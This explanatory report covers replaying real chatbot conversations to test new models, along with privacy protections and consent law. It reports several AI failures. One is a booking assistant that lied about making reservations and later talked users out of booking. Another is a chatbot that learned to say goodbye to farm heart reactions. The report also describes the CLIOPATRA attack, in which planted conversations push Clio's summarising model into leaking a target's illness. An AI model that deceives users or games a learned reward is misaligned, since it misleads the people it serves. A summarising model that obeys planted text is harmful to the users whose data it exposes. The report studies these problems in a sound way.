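Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful examples with another model worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant whose tool had failed stopped lying about having made the reservation and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

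The results come from simulated users and old models, so they don't show how often this happens in real products, but they do give developers a reason to test on real traffic. If 1% of conversations resemble therapy and 2% of those involve a vulnerable user, the harmful pattern could appear in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, often enough for a large replay to find. The grader still has to detect it, and Williams and colleagues found that language models could identify blatant encouragement but sometimes missed subtler steering.

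Meta tried the approach on real users, who can attach a heart emoji to replies from its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply is to receive a heart. They then used its scores both to train new chatbots and to predict, before release, how users would react.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, average scores on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Han and colleagues therefore proposed using the score to help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But none of those ten versions had been trained directly on the score.

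When the researchers did train on it, these were the results, compared with a version that ignored hearts:

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but hearts had become a worse sign of a good conversation.

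Users also attached hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so in tests with a million prompts per version, the 28% rise was an increase from roughly 1,000 hearts to 1,280. Hearts were most common in areas such as emotional bonding and personal writing. Someone who used the chatbot for tax questions and never clicked a heart still got a bubblier assistant that asked half as many follow-up questions.

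### Tuning for Chatbot Arena

Public rankings can have the same effect. On Chatbot Arena, the site behind much of LMSYS-Chat-1M, visitors submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies advertise high ranks, so they have a strong incentive to please these particular visitors.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a company could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

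| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, hardly changed. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. They have strong evidence that training on Arena data raises Arena scores, but the MMLU result doesn't prove that the improvement is useless elsewhere. Chat data is unlikely to teach a model facts, and it may well have improved the model's answers for other people too. Asking a different group of users, such as office workers, which version they prefer would be a stronger test.

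Some of the gain could come from repeated prompts. In the Arena conversations that Singh and colleagues received through their own models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company with one month's data therefore already has some of the next month's test prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

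"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. Their training experiment doesn't depend on how the Arena treats companies, so the conflict of interest matters more for their criticism of its policies.

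### Moderation systems that choose their own data

Content moderation has a related problem, because developers often use a classifier to help choose the training examples for its successor. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) explains how OpenAI did this with its moderation service's classifier. The latest version scored a large random batch of traffic. Human reviewers then labelled messages from three streams: those with high scores, those classified with the least confidence, and those drawn at random.

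About 40% of the messages chosen this way contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. But when the classifier confidently scores a harmful message as safe, reviewers can find it only through random sampling. Suppose a new slang term for a threat appears in one message out of 10,000 and the classifier doesn't recognise it. If reviewers label 700 random messages in each round, they will see the term about once every 14 rounds.

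The classifier also learned accidental patterns from its data. It could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. It gave high hate scores to text with a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Markov and colleagues found such errors by deleting words until the score changed and by having people try to fool the classifier. They then added invented examples to correct the errors.

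Language is a clearer case of overfitting to users. Only about 5% of the training examples were non-English, and the team had not rigorously tested other languages, because most of OpenAI's traffic was in English. That suited OpenAI's users in 2022 but not those who came later. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the successor is more accurate, especially outside English. OpenAI still trains it in a loop of real traffic, active learning and expert labels, so the random stream remains important.

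A safety test can also miss harms that were missed by the classifier used to build it. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used a moderation filter's scores to choose test conversations from WildChat, so harmful messages that the filter scored as safe could not enter the test.

The best-known analysis of such loops, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), studies software that sends officers where past records show the most crime. Officers then find more crime there because that is where they are looking, and their reports go back into the software. The paper proves that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

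The same could happen in moderation. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 posts break the rules in each of two languages, and reviewers read 1,000 posts a day in whichever language has more recorded violations. If one language starts with 11 and the other with 10, after ten days the counts will be about 111 and 10. Anyone who trains or tests a classifier on those records will conclude that the first language is far more dangerous. Ensign and colleagues showed that a system can learn the true rates if it corrects each finding for how likely police officers were to be in that place. Pinterest weights its sampled posts in the same way. The correction fails for a language that nobody checks.

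### Evidence that reuse does less damage

Reusing a test doesn't always lead to serious overfitting. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public tests, and many suspected that some of the reported progress wasn't real. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of these tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

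Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of at least a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old images, the newest models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

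Even that difference was partly due to regression to the mean. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noise in how Recht's team had matched the images' difficulty explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

Choosing the best-scoring of many models also inflates its score only slightly when the test set is large. The best of 20 equally good models will score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, a standard error is a small fraction of a percentage point.

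A hard-case set with 500 conversations has a much larger standard error, about 1.8 points if a model fails 20% of them. Its creators also chose cases they want fixed, so developers have more reason to train on similar ones. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that reusing a large, varied test is no reason to panic, but weaker evidence about a small set of known failures. It also provides little evidence about overfitting to users, because the new images came from the same source as the old ones. Even so, accuracy dropped after a small change in how people selected the images.

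### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to draw a fresh sample for every launch, which replay makes fairly easy. Scores from different samples aren't directly comparable, so the developer has to run the old model again on each new set. A hard-case set takes more work to replace, because somebody has to find and check new failures.

Splitting the data by time means training on conversations before a certain date and testing on later ones. This resembles a real launch, but the developer can't train on its newest data. A split by time also doesn't remove repeated prompts, as the Arena figures show. Deleting every repeat from the test would make it less representative, because real users repeat themselves. Reporting the rate both with and without repeats would show how much they matter.

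A random split can also put the same person's conversations in both the training data and the test. Suppose each user has 20 conversations and the developer puts a random 10% of all conversations in the test. Almost every test conversation will have others from the same person in the training data, perhaps about the same illness or the same piece of code. The developer can prevent this by keeping all of a user's conversations on one side of the split. It has to do so before it removes the account links, or keep a coded label for each user, which makes the data less anonymous. It may also need to keep conversations that share a template on the same side, because different users can paste the same jailbreak.

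None of these splits measures how well a model will serve people unlike its current users. To estimate that, a developer can leave one region or language out of the training feedback and then test the model on it. User populations do change. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a test made from the early traffic would have contained almost no Russian prompts.

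Holding out a language disadvantages its speakers, who get a model that nobody has tuned for them. It would be wrong to withhold a known safety fix from them just to keep the test uncontaminated. A developer could instead withhold only preference data, such as thumbs-up clicks, and change the held-out language with each model. The developer also needs a separate, larger sample of conversations in that language, because a language that makes up 1% of traffic accounts for only 1,000 of every 100,000 replayed conversations, too few to measure a rare harm.

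Finally, a developer can separate test data from training data, so that the people who train the model can't see the test conversations or generate similar ones. OpenAI did something like this in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. A separate attacker model that had supplied no training data wrote half of the fixed prompts. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests. It also held out the attackers in its multi-turn tests. This is good evidence that Astra learned more than a list of known attacks, though a new human attacker may differ from OpenAI's attackers more than those attackers differ from one another.

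Developers have to keep the test separate from their day-to-day decisions as well as from the training data. If a team sees the test score every week and keeps whatever raises it, the model will gradually fit the test even though nobody trains on it. A developer can limit this by using one test set for daily work and opening another only before a release. It also helps if the release test measures something that training did not reward. For GPT-4o, the expert testers' impressions were closer to such a measure than the A/B test was.

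A strict rule against training on test conversations is hardest to defend when a test shows that a model is hurting people. The developer should fix the failure, even if that means training on the conversation, and then stop using that conversation as a test. The developer will need to find a replacement, which will take longer the better the fix works.

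## What the logs reveal about people, and how they are protected

A developer has to copy and process more of what people have told a chatbot if it uses larger samples, draws fresh samples for every launch or runs checks after release. The privacy risk is that someone could learn about a person from this material, which in a replay evaluation includes the stored prefixes, the candidate model's new replies, the grader's notes and the published results.

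Suppose a nurse in a small town asks a chatbot to help her complain that her manager told colleagues about her epilepsy. The prefix contains her draft, the candidate's reply may repeat the diagnosis in a polished letter, and the grader may write that a nurse at a rural clinic wants to report a breach of medical privacy. If the developer publishes the conversation as an example, her manager could recognise her even if her name is removed.

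### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 customers, for researchers to use. It had replaced each account name with a number, but all of one person's searches had the same number. Reporters at The New York Times read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down, but people had already copied it.

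Arnold could be identified because one number linked all her searches, though no single search identified her. A replay sample that doesn't link conversations from the same account avoids much of this risk, but one long conversation can reveal as much as dozens of searches.

WildChat shows how much personal detail can survive redaction. Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio tool and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues then ran a commercial detector on 5,000 of the English conversations, and it still found personal information in more than 70% of them.

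Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, many of them from requests for stories, and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for a web address, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that anyone could identify 70% of the users. But the researchers also found a passport number, access keys for online services and the contact details of real people. Personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where users may not have realised they were disclosing anything. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The researchers alerted WildChat's creators, who, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), took steps to remove the additional details.

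WildChat's equivalent of AOL's numbers is a hash of each visitor's internet address, a code that looks random but is always the same for the same address. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes to link one person's conversations, and Hicke and Tomlinson did so to study how users change over time. Someone trying to identify a user could use the same links to combine details from different conversations.

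A language model can also guess facts the user never stated. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open-weight model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

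The result for country may be less impressive than it looks, because it's unclear whether the researchers also removed place names before this test, and a mention of Lagos would reveal the country. The model also relied on stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A wrong guess can harm someone too, if an advertiser or employer acts on it.

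These histories averaged roughly a thousand messages per user. The first 5% contained most of the signal for country and gender, but that is still about 50 messages, far more than most prefixes contain. A replay that stores one unlinked conversation per person therefore exposes much less than a full history.

### From the log to the published rate

The first protection in OpenAI's replays is de-identification. In the nurse's conversation, the software would probably delete her name and the clinic's, but might leave her job, the size of the town and her illness.

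An automated grader then reads the conversation in place of an employee. Far fewer people see private messages as a result, but some still do, because measuring the rate of a rare harm accurately requires people to check the flagged replies. Flagged conversations about self-harm or sexual content are likely to be among the most private in the sample. The developer can limit the exposure by having the grader record only a category, but a reviewer who sees only the category can't tell whether the grader was right.

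OpenAI publishes only aggregate findings. Readers can learn almost nothing about any one user from a rate of 12 per 100,000, but they can learn more from detailed results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the publisher hides the count for high frustration, readers can work out that it is one. This becomes a problem if they can also find out whose conversation it was.

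A minimum group size reduces this risk by hiding any group with too few conversations or users. The developer also has to restrict access to the underlying files and delete them after a fixed time. It has to delete the new replies and the grader's notes as well as the prefixes, because any of them could reveal the nurse's diagnosis.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how the tool turns conversations into descriptions of broad patterns.

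A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. For the nurse, the answer might be "help with a complaint about a manager". Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Finally, another model checks the descriptions and removes any that reveal private details. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

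As a test of these protections, a language model rated the privacy of the text at three stages in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It flagged about 10% of the raw conversations as containing information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After the first step the share fell to about 1.5%, and the model flagged none of the final group descriptions. It had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, which is good evidence that it recognises obvious leaks.

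The audit's finding of no leaks is not conclusive. If each group contained about 100 conversations, as in the researchers' cost estimate, the audit covered only about 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The model doing the rating may also miss the same details as the models that wrote the descriptions, such as the fact that a town has only one clinic. Tamkin and colleagues accept this risk.

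In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. According to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's account of the pilot, each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and received only descriptions and totals. Anthropic's staff read every description before sharing it. The company also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone.

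The auditors couldn't identify any users. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description contained wording from the project. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is stronger evidence than a language model's ratings because the auditors were actively trying to break the protections. However, they worked only from finished results and couldn't influence what went into them.

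These protections also don't apply to all of Anthropic's uses of Clio. When the company searches for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one search, Clio found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic had to identify the accounts to ban them. Safety evaluation may require similar access, so the privacy figures from Clio's research use don't show how well a safety team protects the same conversations.

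### An attack on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens if an attacker can add their own conversations. They built a local copy of Clio, filled it with 1,000 WildChat conversations and added an invented medical conversation as the target. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. To learn the disease, the attacker planted conversations designed to land in the same group as the target's and to make the summarising model reveal what the target had written.

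When the copy used Claude models, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases. A language model that saw no summaries guessed correctly in 22%. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker guessed only when the summary appeared to reveal the disease. It guessed in 17% of cases and was right every time.

The attack became much less effective as the collection grew. When there were 100,000 conversations and the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 2% of targets. The researchers argue that even a few reliable disclosures are a serious breach, and they're right that a low average success rate doesn't reassure the people whose illnesses the attack exposes. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but in a separate test, such checks missed major leaks.

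Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult on the real system, because the attacker doesn't know when a study will take place or which conversations will be randomly sampled. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample has to submit about 49,000. Even then, the target's own conversation has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being sampled.

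Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. They think only a formal guarantee will be enough. Kairouz also helped design a system that offers one, so he has some stake in that conclusion, though his stake doesn't affect the experiment's results.

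A replay that publishes only rates isn't vulnerable to this attack, because it publishes no text that could contain a secret. An audit that groups strange replies into themes and describes each one could be vulnerable if the developer published the descriptions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a system publishes. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes the nurse's conversation. A system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

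Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

The number ε controls how different the two cases can look. At ε = 0 (and δ = 0), the results are equally likely with or without her conversation, so they can't reveal anything about it. A larger ε allows more to leak. The number δ is an extra allowance, often tiny or zero.

Systems usually do this by adding random noise. Suppose a developer wants to publish how many conversations in a sample mention epilepsy at work. The true count is 12 with the nurse's conversation and 11 without it. The developer adds noise that satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0, so the published number is usually within one or two of the truth. The chance of publishing exactly 12 is about 46% if her conversation is in the sample and 17% if it isn't, a ratio of e, or about 2.7. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the sample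 could become at most 73% sure that it was after seeing the number.

Publishing rates this way makes them only slightly less accurate. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, while a count of 12 already has a sampling error of about 3.5. If one reply can count towards two categories of harm, the noise has to be about twice as large, which is still tolerable.

Text is much harder to protect. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, replaces the weakest parts of a Clio-like process. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description receives only the most frequent keywords, so planted instructions can't make it repeat something the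 nurse wrote.

The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many topics from an unprotected system's summaries it preserved. In the table, ε is the total for Urania's three protected steps and excludes a further 1 for choosing the keyword list. The third column is e^ε, the largest factor by which one conversation could change the odds of a given result, apart from the allowance δ.

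| Setting | Total ε | Largest change in odds | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 16 | about 8.9 million times | 72% |
| Low | 13 | about 440,000 times | 46% |
| Medium | 7 | about 1,100 times | 27% |
| High | 4 | about 55 times | 8% |

Even the setting labelled "high" would in theory allow the manager to go from 50% to 98% sure. This is a worst case, and a real attacker would probably learn much less. But at settings where the formal guarantee starts to give meaningful protection, most of the topics have disappeared. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, and small topics are presumably the most likely to be lost.

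Another language model preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak reassurance for a safety team, because a summary can be clear and pleasant to read while leaving out an unusual failure. Both kinds of summary also scored below 1.4 out of 5 on how well they described individual conversations.

The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so if the nurse had 20 conversations in the collection, the total ε for her would be up to 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. Differential privacy limits only what the system publishes, so it doesn't stop an employee or hacker from reading the stored logs.

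Researchers are still looking for methods that lose less information. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares its approach with a baseline modelled on Urania, in which the writing model receives only keywords and a noisy group size.

### What protection costs an evaluation

Redaction can remove information a grader needs. If a user asks for a cruel poem about someone and the software deletes the name, the grader can't tell whether the target is a classmate, a president or a cartoon character. If a reply makes a claim about someone whose name is missing, nobody can check whether the claim is true.

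Redaction can also change the reply, because the candidate model gets a gap or a placeholder where the live model received the real name. This might even help the candidate detect a replay. The effect is probably small for a typical category, because OpenAI's rebuilt simulation was fairly accurate when it replayed a model on its own traffic, presumably with redacted prefixes. It could still be large for harms aimed at particular people.

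Minimum group sizes hide rare harms. If a study of 250,000 conversations drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations, a harm has to occur in at least 20 of every 100,000 conversations to appear in the results, even if the software groups every case correctly. At the rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, such a study could miss about half of the 20 categories. Raising the minimum would protect users better but hide more harms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

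Mistakes are also harder to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the original text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one set of results because it strongly suspected a badly worded question had distorted them. It also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. A safety team that trusted such results could greatly overestimate how often its model fails.

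A developer that deletes conversations quickly can't re-check its results later. If OpenAI had deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have lost all of its prefixes for GPT-5.4 before the comparison with live traffic started. It could have kept the counts, but it couldn't have run an improved grader on the old replies or found out why a forecast had failed. Keeping a small random subset for longer would allow some checks and expose fewer people than keeping everything, though the subset would contain few examples of rare harms.

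### When a court wants the logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for training models on their articles. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. That requirement ended later in the year, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

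The sample was about 15 times as large as the one in OpenAI's replay study. The users in it weren't parties to the case, and someone who had asked ChatGPT about a divorce had little reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers might read the conversation. De-identification and court restrictions on access limited the exposure, but users couldn't prevent it.

The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). Deleting a log can protect the people in it, but the other side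 in a lawsuit may see the deletion as destroying evidence.

In September, the US government backed OpenAI on the copyright question (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). In early November, the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for the judge to rule on whether the case could be decided without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

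A developer can promise to delete conversations on schedule, but a court can order it to keep them while a dispute lasts. Each replay of a conversation also creates more copies and notes that a court could ask for. The surest protection is never to store the text, or to delete it before anyone has a legal reason to demand it.

### Keeping less data

A developer could use real conversations only as templates for invented ones. It might reduce the nurse's request to "an employee complains that a manager shared health information", then have a language model write a new conversation about a teacher in another country. If the developer then deletes the original, nobody can recover the nurse's wording from the test.

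The new conversation keeps only what the summary captured. For example, one Ash user wrote messages in a private code. A summary would probably have turned them into an ordinary mention of self-harm, and the test would have lost what made the case difficult. If the summaries also have to satisfy strict differential privacy, Urania's results suggest that many topics would never reach the model that writes the conversations.

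Language models may also be poor at writing the conversations that matter most for safety. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write almost 20,000 ordinary conversations and about as many on harmful subjects. Clio assigned 94% of the ordinary ones to the right category but only 84% of the harmful ones. The researchers think one reason is that Claude was evasive when writing harmful conversations, which made the data worse. A developer could get such conversations more easily from a model with its safeguards removed, but would then have to control access to that model as well.

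Models may also recognise invented conversations as tests more easily. GPT-5.2 recognised coding tests that were mostly synthetic far more often than it recognised replays, but those tests weren't modelled on individual real conversations. A fair experiment would run the same candidate model on real prefixes and on synthetic versions of them, then compare both sets of rates with those in live use.

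Public conversations are a better-tested substitute. OpenAI's forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private traffic, but for a rough forecast, a developer might reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid using its own users' conversations. There is still a privacy problem, because anyone can download the public conversations, and some people revealed far more in them than they may have realised.

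Mireshghallah and colleagues would prefer models that run on the user's own device, or encrypted data. Either would protect the nurse much better than redaction, but the developer can't replay her conversation if it can't read it. Less drastically, the developer could replay each conversation within days, store only the grader's labels and delete the text. The forecast would be just as accurate, since it needs only the counts. But the developer could no longer correct the grader later, so it would have to test the grader thoroughly before deleting the text.

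## What users agreed to

Technical protections lower the risk that using people's conversations will hurt them, but they don't give people a say in whether their conversations are used. Even if software removes every identifying detail from the nurse's conversation, no employee reads it, and the developer deletes it within a week, she could still object that she asked for help with a letter and never agreed to take part in a test. Similarly, someone whose flatmate reads her diary has a complaint even if the flatmate tells nobody.

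A dataset can have good consent and poor privacy, or the reverse. WildChat's visitors explicitly opted in to publication, though in return for free access to GPT-4, and anyone can now download what they wrote. OpenAI's replays expose people far less, but many of those people probably never looked at the setting that included them.

### The current terms

Most users agree to a developer's terms without studying them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of six US developers as of May 2025, and updated their account when Anthropic changed its terms. They read 28 documents, including six for OpenAI, because the main privacy policies often left out important details about chat data. All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The study covers what companies disclose, so it can't show whether they follow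 their policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that such policies are long and vague and require college-level reading ability.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out by choosing "do not train on my content". The page doesn't mention replaying old conversations to test new models. In practice, people who opt out of training are also excluded from the ChatGPT replay sample, which OpenAI says is in line with its privacy policy. Users therefore can't allow safety testing while refusing training.

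OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, allows the company to de-identify personal data and use it for research. The clause that permits this doesn't refer to the training setting, so OpenAI could arguably replay de-identified conversations from people who had opted out of training.

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they opted in, reported a conversation or triggered a safety flag. It changed this in August 2025 (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps data for five years if users agree and 30 days if they don't. The company presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*,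 describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to answer the question but the policy now permits training unless they turn it off.

The wording changed again in July 2026. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the opt-out used to cover training models and improving services, and now covers training and improving "Anthropic AI models". The policy also lists a separate purpose for which Anthropic may use conversations, research "excluding model training". A replay could count as improving a model, which a user can refuse, or as research, which the opt-out may not cover. Anthropic tells users in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that they still control whether their conversations improve its models, but this doesn't settle which purpose a replay falls under.

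Anthropic explicitly names safety research as an exception to its training opt-out. If its systems flag a conversation for safety review, it may use that conversation for safety research even if the user has opted out of training. Because the exception covers only flagged conversations, it can supply hard cases but not a representative sample.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, turning off the Keep activity setting stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may have people review them to protect users and the public. The setting doesn't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services, so replaying truly anonymous conversations might be possible even when it is off. Turning it off also disables some Gemini features, such as the connection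 to Google Workspace.

The table compares these terms with Meta's. The information about Meta and about Google's default comes from King and colleagues and dates from May 2025.

| Developer | Training on consumers' chats by default | What opting out doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Training on whole conversations that the user rates |
| Anthropic | Yes, though users see the choice | Use of conversations that the user reports or safety systems flag |
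| Google | Yes | Safety review, use of feedback and creation of anonymised data |
| Meta | Yes | Not applicable, since Meta offered no clear way to opt out |

None of the three developers whose current terms are described here gives consumers a separate choice about safety evaluation. OpenAI comes closest with its business customers, whose data it doesn't use for training by default. It tells those who volunteer to share API data that it will use the data for both "future evaluation and training", but they still can't choose one without the other. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded commercial customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which business customers get privacy by default while consumers have to ask for it.

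### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, for each use of personal data. AI developers often rely on another basis, legitimate interests, which allows a use without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate aim that people's interests and rights don't outweigh. OpenAI claims this basis for improving its services and conducting research. Google claims it for using chats to make Gemini's answers safer and more accurate, but asks for consent before using voice recordings to improve its services. People can object to a use based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

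The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how to apply this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The company must first identify a real, lawful and clearly stated interest. It must then show that it can't reasonably achieve its aim in a less intrusive way. Last, it must weigh its interest against the effects on people, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect their data to be used this way.

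Safety testing clearly qualifies as a legitimate interest. Necessity is more debatable, because a developer could replay public conversations instead. OpenAI's forecasts were noticeably less accurate when it used public conversations. That is a decent argument for using private ones, but not for using a million when 100,000 would be enough. The case is weakest on whether users would reasonably expect this use. The Board warned that mentioning a use in a privacy policy isn't enough to make people expect it, and few ChatGPT users are likely to have guessed that a future model would answer their old messages.

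The opinion leaves out two questions that are important for chat logs. One is purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. To judge compatibility, regulators consider how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect people. The GDPR treats reuse for statistics or scientific research as compatible if the company has suitable safeguards. A replay that produces only rates looks much like statistics, but that defence is weaker if staff then use individual conversations to fix the model.

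The opinion also doesn't analyse sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life. To process this data, a company needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, as well as legitimate interests. Any large random sample of chats will contain sensitive data, so this may be the most serious legal obstacle to replay in Europe. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but a conversation can still identify someone after software has removed the names.

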